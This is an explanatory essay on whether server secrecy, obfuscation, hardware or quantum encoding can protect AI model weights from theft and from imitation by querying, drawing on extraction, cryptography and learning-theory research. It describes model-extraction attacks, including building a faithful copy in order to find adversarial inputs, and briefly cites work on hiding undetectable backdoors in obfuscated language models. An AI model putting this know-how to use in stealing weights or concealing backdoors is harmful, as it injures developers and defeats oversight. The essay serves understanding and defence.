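# Whether secret or uncopyable programs can protect AI models from theft and imitation

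## What can be stolen from an AI system

An AI model is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a typed question, and returns an answer. Programmers write only a small part of it by hand. Its answers depend mostly on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts their number in the billions. Finding good values is expensive, so many developers keep the weights secret and sell only the answers.

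Someone can steal an AI model by copying the program, including its weights. They can also imitate it without the owner's consent by asking it questions, recording the answers and training another program to give similar ones. A defence that prevents copying may do nothing to prevent imitation, because the imitator needs only the model's answers.

### The weights, the function and the method

Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which compute in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers *a* and returns *g*(*Aa* + *B*), in the notation of *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). *A* is a table of weights, *B* is a list of further weights called biases, and *g* is a simple fixed rule. A common choice for *g* is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Each layer's result is the input to the next, and the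 last layer's result is the model's answer. The number of layers, their sizes and the choice of *g* make up the architecture. Anyone who has the architecture and the file of weights can run the model.

The most direct theft is copying the file that holds a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American policy research institute RAND, describes weights as the parameters that encode a model's core intelligence. Producing them takes large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and RAND warns that a thief who gets the weights can exploit all of that for his own ends. According to 盧 (2026), in *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施*, US senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote in a letter to nine AI companies that stolen weights are more like the finished product than a blueprint.

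OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many instances of Chinese companies training their own tools on answers from the two firms' models, but few cases of stolen weights have come to light, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The US government has since also accused Chinese firms of large-scale imitation, according to AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026). The small number of known weight thefts is weak evidence that the files are safe, because copying a file leaves the original in place and its owner may never notice.

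The function is the complete pairing of inputs with answers that the file computes. Many different files compute the same function. Suppose a neuron, a single unit of a layer, multiplies its input by 2, applies ReLU and passes the result on multiplied by 3. For an input of 1 it contributes 6. A neuron with the weights 4 and 1.5 contributes the same amount for this and every other input. Jagielski and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to recover the exact weights of a ReLU network from its answers, however many one collects. Reordering the neurons within a layer, or adding one that never contributes, would also leave every answer unchanged. At most, a thief can use the answers to find some network that computes the same function, which is enough if he only wants to use the model. He may have trouble confirming that he has found one, because deciding from two sets of weights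 whether the networks always agree is NP-hard. This means that nobody knows a procedure that does it in feasible time for every pair.

The training method is a separate asset. It consists of the examples, the architecture and the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer fixes before training, such as how large a correction to make after each batch of examples. Finding a good combination often costs more than the final training run, according to Jagielski and colleagues. They cite a Google model of 340 million parameters whose training run took hardware costing 61,000 dollars. Collecting the examples is a further expense. Some companies keep hyperparameters secret even from their customers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on model theft and defences, mentions training services from Amazon and Microsoft that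 search for good hyperparameters for a customer but don't disclose them to that customer.

Someone who steals the entire training method still lacks the exact input-output function of the original model. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) reports a study that gave the imitator all of the original's training data and hyperparameters. The best retrained network agreed with the original on 93.4% of inputs, and the paper attributes the remaining disagreement to randomness in training both networks. Training usually adjusts a network using randomly drawn batches of examples, so two runs drift apart. Someone who steals the method can expect a model of similar quality that makes somewhat different mistakes.

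In the other direction, weights give away part of the method. Training often minimises a sum *L*(*θ*) + *λR*(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the weights, *L* measures errors on the training examples, *R* is a penalty that discourages overcomplicated solutions, and the hyperparameter *λ* sets the balance between the two. At the minimum the slope of the sum is zero:

∇*L*(*θ*) + *λ*∇*R*(*θ*) = 0

A thief who has *θ* and can compute both slopes can therefore solve for *λ*. Oliynyk and colleagues report that Wang and Gong did this for several kinds of model, including neural networks. So the file gives a thief the function immediately and, with work, some of the method, but no one can recover the exact file from the function alone.

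### Selling answers and handing over programs

Many commercial models run on computers that the model's owner controls. The customer sends an input over the internet and receives an answer, typically for a fee per query, without seeing the architecture or the weights. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this machine learning as a service.

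Under the other arrangement, the customer receives the program and runs it on their own machine. Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, are the extreme case. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) explains that anyone who holds the weights can alter the model or remove its safety behaviour, and that safeguards run by the developer no longer apply to every copy. A company that licenses a program to a hospital or installs one in a phone gives up the same physical control, but does not intend to give up the weights. Most of the technical ideas for protecting programs in hostile hands are meant to keep the weights secret in this situation.

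A company that sells a model's answers gives customers query access, which means they can only choose inputs and see the outputs. Researchers call a model with only this kind of access a black box, and a model whose architecture and weights the attacker knows a white box. An image classifier might return only the label "cat", or it might return a probability for every label, say 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for fox and 0.05 for dog. The probabilities show how close the model came to giving a different answer. They are computed from raw scores called logits, one per label, using the softmax rule, which divides *e* raised to a label's score by the sum of *e* raised to each label's score. Some attacks need the probabilities or logits, while others need only the labels.

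The number of queries an attack needs also affects how hard it is to carry out. Oliynyk and colleagues give the example of an attack that needs 3,000 queries on a service that allows 1,000 free queries a day, so an attacker who pays nothing needs three days to collect the data. A server's owner can also monitor queries, restrict who may send them, and make the answers less precise. For such reasons, Zhao and colleagues credit black-box access with some inherent protection against theft, while Oliynyk and colleagues insist that it does not protect a model. Both claims are true because they concern different assets. Black-box access keeps the weights on the server, but the answers gradually reveal the function the model computes.

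Anyone who has a runnable program can query it without the daily caps, per-answer fees and log monitoring that a hosted service could impose. A technique that stops customers from reading or copying the program therefore still leaves them everything they need to try to imitate it.

### Agreement with the original and correctness on the task

How good is a copy? Write *O*(*x*) for the original's answer to an input *x*, *C*(*x*) for the copy's answer, and *y* for the correct one. Jagielski and colleagues separate two measures:

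- Accuracy is the probability that *C*(*x*) = *y*, over the inputs that the task presents.
- Fidelity is the probability that *C*(*x*) = *O*(*x*), over whatever inputs the thief cares about.

A copy *C* is functionally equivalent to the original *O* if *C*(*x*) = *O*(*x*) for every possible input *x*. Its fidelity is then perfect whichever inputs one uses to measure it.

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets the first six right and the last four wrong. Three copies of it could look like this (Y for yes, N for no):

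| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | Y | N | | |
| Original | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N | N | Y | N | Y | 60% | |
| Copy A | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | Y | N | 100% | 60% |
| Copy B | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N | N | Y | N | Y | 60% | 100% |
| Copy C | N | Y | N | N | N | N | Y | N | Y | N | 60% | 20% |

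Copy A is a better product than Copy B but a less faithful replica, since Copy B reproduces every mistake the original makes. Copy C has exactly the original's accuracy but agrees with it on only two questions, so equal test scores are poor evidence that one model derives from another.

The measures can diverge only so far, because two programs that both answer an input correctly also agree on it. They can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. If the original is wrong on a share *e* of a set of inputs and the copy on a share *e′*, fidelity on that set is at least 1 − *e* − *e′*. Copy C has this minimum fidelity, 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Two programs that are each right 97% of the time must agree at least 94% of the time. The choice of measure therefore matters most on tasks where the original is often wrong.

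The standard for a good copy also depends on the thief's purpose. A thief who wants to use or sell the model cares about accuracy and would welcome a copy more accurate than the original. Jagielski and colleagues contrast this thief with an attacker on reconnaissance, who builds a copy to study it and then attack the original. The attacker may, for instance, look for small changes to an image that make the copy misclassify it, then try the changed images on the original. This attacker needs fidelity, which means the copy must match the original's answers, including its mistakes. Fidelity is also easier to check than accuracy, because the attacker can get the original's answers through query access and doesn't need to know the correct ones.

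Both definitions assume that answers come from a fixed list. A language model can word the same reply in many ways, so anyone measuring how well a copy agrees with it must first decide what counts as the same reply.

### Why files can be duplicated and quantum states cannot

A customer who receives an ordinary program can always copy it, because a machine that can read the program's bits to run it can also write them somewhere else. Scrambling the program's text does not prevent this, since a copy of the scrambled version runs just as well. In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, Aaronson (2011) attributes the long difficulty that makers of software and music discs have had in enforcing their rights to this fact. He sets aside remedies that rely on a server and looks for software that customers can possess in full but cannot copy. He considers this impossible with classical information,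 the kind that ordinary computers store.

Quantum mechanics may offer a way to prevent copying. The no-cloning theorem says that no procedure can turn an arbitrary unknown quantum state, the complete physical condition of a system such as a single photon, into two independent, perfect copies. Physicists describe how alike two states are by their overlap *s*, which runs from 0 (a measurement can tell them apart with certainty) to 1 (they are the same state). The operations that could be used for copying leave overlaps unchanged. But a copier would turn each state into a pair of identical states, and the overlap between the two pairs would be *s*². So *s* would have to equal *s*², which is true only of 0 and 1. No single machine can therefore copy two states whose overlap lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary files can be copied because their bits are states with overlap 0.

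The no-cloning theorem has limits that matter for protecting software. It applies to unknown states, so an owner who knows how he prepared a state can prepare more of them for sale. It also forbids only perfect copies; the best universal copier for a single quantum bit produces copies that pass for the original five times in six. Most importantly, the theorem restricts the copying of states, but a thief wants a working program in any form. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) claims only that no-cloning blocks naive copying, and it excludes learnable functions, those for which a thief could build an independent program from the answers alone.

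### Five defences and two thefts

Owners can keep the program on a server. If they must hand it over, they can obfuscate it, which means rewriting it so that it still runs but its text reveals as little as possible about how it works. They can also tie it to hardware that executes the weights without releasing them or, in theory, encode it in a quantum state. They can limit how many answers users get, make the answers less detailed, or monitor who asks. Each defence has to be assessed separately against each kind of thief.

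| Defence | Copying the program | Imitating its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Server secrecy | Who can still reach the file of weights? | How much of the function do the sold answers give away? |
| Obfuscation | What use is a duplicate that runs but that nobody can read? | Can hidden code protect a function whose answers are in plain view? |
| Hardware | Can someone who owns the machine get the weights out of it? | Does the machine limit what its owner may ask? |
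| Quantum encoding | Can a thief turn one working program into two? | For which functions do the answers suffice to build an ordinary program? |
| Limits on answers | Can restricted answers keep the weights from being worked out? | How many answers does an imitator need, and what do honest customers lose? |

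## Keeping the code secret on a server or by obfuscation

An owner who sells only a model's answers still has to store its weights, and each machine needs a readable copy of them in memory while running the model. Keeping the weights secret therefore depends on ordinary computer security. An intruder who copies the weights file gets the whole model without having to query it.

### Break-ins and insiders

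RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights. They fall into nine categories, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary of the study by the law firm Hogan Lovells. One category is running unauthorised code on the owner's machines. The attacker may exploit a flaw that the owner could have repaired but didn't, or a zero-day, for which no repair exists yet. Another is misusing existing credentials. The thief may steal an authorised user's login or, as an insider, already have one.

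RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity, from opportunistic criminals after money to state operations with large resources, and estimates how feasible each attack method is for each kind of attacker. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, explains the levels by the attackers a company can withstand: amateurs at SL1, crime syndicates or insiders at SL3, and, at SL5, a state's cyber forces that have made the company a priority target. Because RAND's feasibility ratings are estimates, a level describes the attacker a company has prepared for and doesn't show that the company has stopped such attacks.

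Weights suit this kind of defence because they form a single file. The owner can limit how many copies exist, where they are stored and who can read them. According to the FAR.AI talk, developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects them to move the files back into data centres. An owner can also cap outgoing traffic, since text answers need very little capacity. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each fills 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send out at one megabyte per second.

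The training method is harder to keep secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same framework to the techniques and design know-how behind AI models, and identifies 44 ways of stealing them. This knowledge is held in source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a thief can learn some of it from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Other recent work focuses on SL5, the top security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, sets out requirements for data centres that develop advanced models, and aims for rules that leave staff productive and can change over time. It defines SL5 modestly, as defences that "could plausibly thwart" priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. All of these measures stop protecting the program once the owner ships it to a customer.

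### Programs that nobody can read

Suppose Alice discovers a fast way of factoring large numbers. She wants to sell Bob a program that breaks a certain cipher by factoring, without teaching him how to factor. The example comes from Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper that first appeared in 2001 and began the theoretical study of obfuscation. Alice needs an obfuscator *O*, a procedure that turns her program *P* into a new program *O*(*P*) with two properties:

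- *O*(*P*) computes the same function as *P*.
- Anything that one can feasibly compute from the text of *O*(*P*), one can also feasibly compute with only oracle access to *P*, which means sending inputs to an idealised box and reading its answers.

Cryptographers call the second property virtual black-box security. An owner with such an obfuscator could give a customer the whole model, and the customer would learn no more about its weights or architecture than by using it over the internet.

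Taken literally, the second property cannot hold for a function that can't be learned from queries. Barak and colleagues point out that Bob can produce *O*(*P*) itself by copying it, while someone with only oracle access could not produce any working program for such a function. They therefore examined much weaker versions of the property, down to hiding a single bit of information about *P*, and proved that no obfuscator achieves even this for every program.

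### A program that betrays itself

The idea of the proof is to build a program whose secrets come out whenever somebody holds a working version of it, however scrambled. Pick two random strings *α* and *β*, each 128 bits long, and write a program *P* with two modes:

- In lookup mode, *P* takes a string *x*. It returns *β* if *x* = *α*, and zeros otherwise.
- In test mode, *P* takes the text of a program *Q*. It runs *Q* in lookup mode on *α* for a limited time. If *Q* returns *β*, then *P* prints both secrets.

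Bob has *O*(*P*) but can't understand any of its code. He runs it in test mode and gives it its own code as input. Because *O*(*P*) behaves exactly as *P* does, it returns *β* on *α*, so it passes the test and prints both secrets. Bob can then use them to write out the original *P*. No obfuscator can prevent this without changing what the program does.

Bob can learn everything from the program's text, but Carol has only oracle access and learns practically nothing from the answers. In lookup mode she sees zeros unless she happens to send *α*, and each attempt has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of succeeding. Test mode doesn't help her either, because she would have to submit a program that returns *β*, which she doesn't know.

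Barak and colleagues prove the result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates acting on bits, and this adds a difficulty that the sketch leaves out. A circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length, which is shorter than its own description, so it can't take its own description as input. The proof gets round this with encryption. *P* outputs *α* with every bit encrypted, and it offers a mode that applies one gate to encrypted bits and returns an encrypted result. Bob goes through his own circuit gate by gate, starting from the encrypted *α*, until he has an encrypted *β*, which he exchanges for the secrets. Carol can't do this because she has no circuit to go through.

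The result leaves open whether an image classifier can be obfuscated, since nobody would train a classifier that tests its own text. But it still holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or *O*(*P*) occasionally gives a wrong answer. Assuming that factoring is hard, or something similar, it also covers threshold circuits of constant depth. Each gate in such a circuit adds up its inputs and checks whether the sum passes a threshold, as the simplest artificial neurons do, so an owner can't avoid the theorem just by keeping a network shallow. Barak and colleagues left open whether some class of useful programs can be obfuscated in this strong sense. Quantum encodings face a similar obstacle.

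### Hiding which version one started from

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker goals, and one of them, indistinguishability obfuscation or iO, has become the centre of the field. Take two circuits *C*₀ and *C*₁ of the same size that give the same answer to every input. An obfuscator achieves iO if no feasible procedure *A* can tell their obfuscated versions apart:

|Pr[*A*(iO(*C*₀)) = 1] − Pr[*A*(iO(*C*₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(*κ*)

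Here *A* outputs 1 or 0 as its guess, and *κ* is a security parameter that the owner can raise to get more protection, though this takes more computation. The quantity negl(*κ*) shrinks faster than 1/*κ*, 1/*κ*², or one over any other fixed power of *κ*.

Two circuits of equal size can compute the same function but split a neuron's weights differently, for example as 2 and 3 or as 4 and 1.5, which both multiply to 6. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides which of the two circuits the owner started from.

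iO hides anything that some circuit with the same size and function could hide. Suppose the owner's circuit is *C*, and another circuit *C*′ of the same size and function hides a certain secret even from people who read it. Then iO(*C*′) hides the secret too, because anyone who has *C*′ could produce iO(*C*′). Since iO(*C*) must look the same as iO(*C*′), it also hides the secret.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) doesn't guarantee that the obfuscated program hides anything. Every working version of the program with *α* and *β* reveals its secrets, including the obfuscated one. The definition of iO also doesn't assure the owner of a trained network that some version of the network conceals how it recognises a cat or a bad loan.

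### What iO costs today

Garg and colleagues published the first general candidate for iO in 2013. It relied on an assumption about the difficulty of a mathematical problem. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, by Lu, Mazor and colleagues, recounts how other researchers later showed that assumption to be insecure. Jain, Lin and Sahai later gave a construction based on assumptions that cryptographers had studied for a long time. Their work settled that iO can exist, as far as anything in cryptography is settled, but didn't make it usable.

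Some newer schemes aim to be simpler and faster but rely on less familiar assumptions. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) starts from functional encryption, in which a special key lets its holder compute *C*(*x*) from an encrypted *x* and learn nothing else about *x*. Earlier methods turn functional encryption into iO by running the encryption procedure again inside the decryption for every bit of the input. Diamond iO replaces this step with matrix multiplications. Suegami and colleagues estimate that the step becomes at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster and takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the obfuscated program's total running time.

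That percentage implies that the whole run would still take more than 10²⁴ seconds, about two million times the age of the universe, even if the improved step took just one nanosecond. Suegami and colleagues themselves say that iO "remains far from practical".

Software exists only for reduced versions. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a podcast newsletter about the team behind Diamond iO, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If "4-bit" refers to the input, the circuit has only 16 possible inputs, and a short table could list all its answers. The full scheme may perform worse than these figures suggest. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, listed what the implementation still lacked: it encrypted one built-in key instead of the entire circuit, it left out the last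 step that leads to iO, and its settings might have provided less security than assumed. The team's project page, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists programs of 64 bits or more as a goal for 2026. For comparison, a 28-by-28-pixel grayscale image with 8 bits per pixel has 6,272 bits.

The security of the faster scheme is also in doubt. One of its assumptions is private-coin evasive LWE, a variant of the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. *Simple and General Counterexamples for Private-Coin Evasive LWE* (Döttling, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to every known variant of that assumption. A counterexample doesn't automatically break a scheme that relies on the assumption, but it removes a reason to trust the scheme. Anyone who wants iO now has to choose between well-studied assumptions and the simpler designs.

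Theory allows obfuscated programs of reasonable size, and the enormous overhead comes from the constructions people have found so far. Lu and colleagues prove that obfuscating a circuit with *s* gates must add a number of gates at least proportional to *s*/log *s*, assuming, as is widely believed, that some problems in the class NP have no fast algorithm, even a randomised one. For a million gates, that minimum is about 50,000 extra gates, ignoring a constant factor. They also cite a method by Ananth, Jain and Sahai that roughly doubles a program's length and adds an amount that does not grow with the program's size.

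Lu and colleagues do show that no general method can obfuscate a short program that consults a large external database, leave the database out of the obfuscator's output, and keep the obfuscated program's size independent of the database's. This result again assumes that NP problems are hard.

### From a neural network to a circuit and back

Obfuscators work on circuits, and neural networks compute with decimal numbers. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, describe how to get from one to the other. Their main subject is sabotage that obfuscation would conceal, but the honest version of their procedure is a general recipe for obfuscating a network. It takes a trained network *f* whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1:

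1. Write each input as a binary fraction and keep the first *k* bits. With *k* = 4, the input 0.7 becomes 1011, which stands for 0.6875.
2. Build a Boolean circuit that does the network's arithmetic on these bits and returns the result in binary.
3. Apply iO to the circuit.
4. Convert the obfuscated circuit into a new neural network *f̃*.

The customer receives the architecture and weights of *f̃*, a network that imitates an obfuscated circuit. These weights need not resemble the ones that training produced.

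Rounding makes *f̃* slightly different from *f*. Let *L* be a limit on how steeply *f* can change, so that moving every input by at most *d* moves the output by at most *Ld*. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the circuit differs from *f* by at most *L*/2*ᵏ*. Their bound for the conversion back comes to 6*L*/2*ᵏ*, so in total

|*f*(*x*) − *f̃*(*x*)| ≤ 7*L*/2*ᵏ*

With *L* = 10 and *k* = 16, the two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.0011. If the model approves a loan whenever its output exceeds 0.5, the obfuscated model can decide differently only for applicants whose score is within 0.0011 of 0.5, so its fidelity to the original is nearly perfect.

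Language models are easier in one respect, because their input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and so the input needs no rounding. The circuit represents each token as a row of bits, one for each entry in the list, with a 1 at the token's position and 0s everywhere else.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and a rough count of gates supports this. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 AND gates, not counting the additions, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for each token it generates. A method that needs hours for a 4-bit circuit is far from able to handle computation on this scale.

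### What the holder of an obfuscated model can still do

Even if perfect obfuscation became practical, it would not stop customers from copying a model they bought. A customer must be able to run the model on his own machine without the owner's help, so the file he receives contains everything the program needs. He can give a copy to a friend, who then also has a working model, even though neither of them can understand the code.

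Even a stronger definition of obfuscation would not stop someone from copying a program and running it, because they don't need to understand the program to do so. Preventing a copy from running requires something outside the file, such as a server that has to take part in running it or a chip that holds a key.

Obfuscation might still help an owner find out who made the copy. Barak and colleagues describe a vendor who alters each customer's program slightly, so that its behaviour identifies the buyer, and then obfuscates it to make the mark hard to remove. Lu and colleagues list such watermarking among the things iO makes possible. Such a mark may deter a customer who fears a lawsuit, but it gives no protection against a thief whom the owner can't sue.

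A customer who holds an obfuscated model can also query it with any input, because obfuscation must preserve the original program's outputs. Virtual black-box security would limit him to this query access, and iO doesn't guarantee a tighter limit. Any imitation method that needs only the model's outputs therefore works on the obfuscated model too, with no server to limit the queries.

Obfuscation cannot protect a function simple enough to work out from its answers. Suppose a company sells an obfuscated program that computes a price *ax* + *b* from a quantity *x*, where *a* and *b* are secret. A customer can enter 0 to get *b*, then enter 1 and subtract *b* from the answer to get *a*. He can then write his own unobfuscated program without the vendor's watermark. If the program had instead computed a pseudorandom function, whose answers no feasible computation can distinguish from random ones,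 he could not have worked out the function this way and would have had to copy the file.

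## What an observer can learn from a program's predictions

Most programs are harder to work out from their answers than the price rule but easier than a pseudorandom function. An observer may lack the information to identify a program, because the answers so far fit many different ones, or the answers may fit only one program that he lacks the computing time to find. The two shortages differ enormously in size, so it helps to measure them separately.

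### How many mistakes an observer has to make

Suppose an observer knows that a hidden program is one of *N* candidates. In each round he sees an input, predicts the answer and then learns the true one. A classical procedure called the halving algorithm tells him what to predict:

1. Keep a list of the candidates that agree with every answer so far.
2. When a new input arrives, run all of them on it and predict the answer that the largest number give.
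3. When the true answer arrives, strike off every candidate that gave a different one.

Suppose an observer has a list of *N* candidate programs that includes the hidden one, and he always predicts the answer that the most candidates give. He will make at most log₂ *N* mistakes, however long he continues. When he is wrong, at least as many candidates gave the predicted answer as gave the true one, so at most half of the list was right, and he removes the rest. The hidden program is never removed, so after *m* mistakes the list has at least one entry and at most *N*/2ᵐ, which means *m* ≤ log₂ *N*. With 1,000 candidates, he makes at most nine mistakes.

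*Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) gives this proof for yes-or-no answers, but the step that halves the list works for any number of possible answers, including the tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

*Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) presents the setting, which goes back to Nick Littlestone, as a game against an adversary. The bound holds no matter who picks the inputs, even if the adversary picks every one to cause a mistake. But it limits only the number of mistakes, not when they occur. If two candidates differ only on a rare input, both stay on the list until that input comes up, perhaps after a million correct predictions.

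Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory of universal prediction, removed the need for a finite list. His predictor considers every possible program and gives a program of *ℓ* bits a starting weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so each extra bit halves the weight. It predicts each next symbol with a probability equal to that symbol's share of the weight still in play. Let *p*ₜ be the probability it gave to the symbol that actually came at step *t*, and let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sequence. For a sequence without randomness, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the bound

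Σₜ (1 − *p*ₜ) ≤ *K* ln 2

The shortest correct program starts with weight 2^(−*K*) and keeps it, so the product of all the *p*ₜ is at least 2^(−*K*). Taking logarithms gives −Σ ln *p*ₜ ≤ *K* ln 2, and the bound follows because 1 − *p* is never more than −ln *p*. If the symbols are bits, the same inequality allows at most *K* wrong predictions, because *p*ₜ is at most ½ at each one, which adds at least ln 2 to −Σ ln *p*ₜ. Halving gives the same result for a finite list, since naming one of *N* candidates takes log₂ *N* bits.

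Language models usually choose each token at random, according to probabilities they have computed. Solomonoff's general theorem covers such sources. Write *μ*(*a* | past) for the true probability that the next symbol is *a*, and *M*(*a* | past) for the predictor's estimate. Then the expected total squared error is finite:

Σₜ E[Σₐ (*M*(*a* | past) − *μ*(*a* | past))²] < *K*(*μ*) ln 2 + *c*

Here *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities, and the constant *c* depends on the programming language used to measure length. This applies to a model that answers questions if every candidate program can read the customer's input before it predicts the answer.

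Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it needs the output of infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print another symbol. Any predictor that a computer can run, however well designed, is wrong at every step about some program only slightly longer than itself. That program runs the predictor on the sequence so far and prints whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) credits Solomonoff with the general result that any predictor with his error bound must be uncomputable.

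How much of the guarantee does a usable approximation keep? Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study predictors that come close to the ideal one on average, as a neural network might after training on sequences from many sources. Let *w* be the weight of one particular source in the ideal mixture, and let *η* be the approximation's average shortfall, measured in bits. They prove that its total squared error on that source is at most a constant times

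log₂(1/*w*) + *η*/*w*

For a source with *w* = 2⁻³⁰ and a shortfall of a thousandth of a bit, the first term is 30 and the second is about a million. Li and Teng show that the loss can be that large. They take an opening run of symbols that is rare in the mixture but certain under one source, and replace the predictions that follow it with coin tosses. Averaged over all sources by weight, the extra error is only of the order of *η*, because other sources hardly ever produce that run. So a predictor can do well on most programs and still fail on the one an imitator wants.

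### Enough information, too little time

Halving is computable, but it may be very slow. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) points out that a straightforward version has to list every surviving candidate in each round. Some families have a shortcut. If a program approves every loan applicant whose score reaches a secret threshold, the observer only has to remember the highest rejected score and the lowest approved score. The majority vote then predicts approval when a new score is above the midpoint between them.

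Two functions with secret 128-bit keys show how much a shortcut matters. Each takes a 128-bit input and returns one bit. Each has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so halving would make at most 128 mistakes on either.

The parity function with key *a* is

*f*ₐ(*x*) = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*₁₂₈*x*₁₂₈ mod 2

An observer can recover a program's key from its predictions if the program returns 1 exactly when the input has an odd number of ones in the positions where the key has a one. When the input contains a single one, the output is the key's bit in that position. With the four-bit key 1011, for example, the inputs 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 return 1, 0, 1 and 1. Recovering a 128-bit key this way takes 128 queries.

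The observer can recover the key even if he can't choose the inputs. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that each answered input gives a linear equation in the unknown key bits, and that these equations can be solved by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time. With 138 random inputs, the chance that the equations leave the key undetermined is below one in a thousand. Solving them takes roughly two million elementary steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

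The other function is a pseudorandom function, and a similar number of answers contains enough information to identify its key. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so after 150 answers the right key is almost certainly the only one left. But known attacks on a well-designed function do little better than trying the keys one at a time, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

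No feasible learner can query a pseudorandom function and produce a program that predicts it correctly 99% of the time, by an argument that Leslie Valiant made in 1984 and Servedio retells. Such a learner could be used to tell a pseudorandom function from a truly random one, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out. Tested on new inputs, its program would be right 99% of the time if the function were pseudorandom, but only half the time if it were truly random, because the answers to new inputs would be fresh coin tosses. The argument holds even if the learner chooses its queries. It assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which follows if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Quantum computers don't change the conclusion if the function withstands quantum attacks, according to *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (2019).

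Useful programs can be unlearnable too. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt messages but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt them. An outsider can encrypt as many messages as he likes, producing examples of ciphertexts with their correct decryptions. If he could learn the decryption program from these examples, the cipher would be insecure. Servedio traces this observation to Michael Kearns and Valiant. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves that a typical class of circuits is hard to learn if and only if it contains pseudorandom functions.

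Even shallow networks can be unlearnable if factoring certain numbers is hard. Servedio cites a proof by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold that, under this assumption, pseudorandom functions can be computed by circuits five layers deep, built from gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. The proof gives no reason to think that training on pictures or text produces an unlearnable network.

A large trained model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 1.6 trillion bits to write down. There are therefore 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion candidates, and an observer who uses halving could make up to 1.6 trillion mistakes. At one mistake a second, that would take about 50,000 years, so the bound is too high to be useful in practice.

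Servedio gives a companion formula for random examples. To be confident, with probability 1 − *δ*, that any candidate that fits all the examples is wrong on at most a share *ε* of further inputs, it suffices to have

*m* = (1/*ε*)(ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*))

examples. With *ε* and *δ* both at 1%, that comes to about 9,300 examples for a 128-bit key and about 110 trillion for the large model.

Both figures are upper limits, and the true requirement may be far smaller, because many settings of the weights compute the same function and one rich observation can reveal a lot. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) describes a case where the total bound "quite uselessly" allows almost a million errors, while a bound that accounts for the first observation allows only a fixed number. The size of the file also doesn't show how hard the search is, since a network with 100 billion weights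 could compute a pseudorandom function or answer "no" to everything.

### Learning as a game

To decide whether a function is learnable, theorists imagine a game:

1. The owner and the observer both know a family of functions. The owner draws one of them, *f*, at random and puts it in a closed box.
2. The observer sends inputs of his choice to the box and reads the answers, for as long as he can afford.
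3. The observer hands over a program *h* and loses access to the box.
4. A referee draws an input *x*. The observer wins if *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

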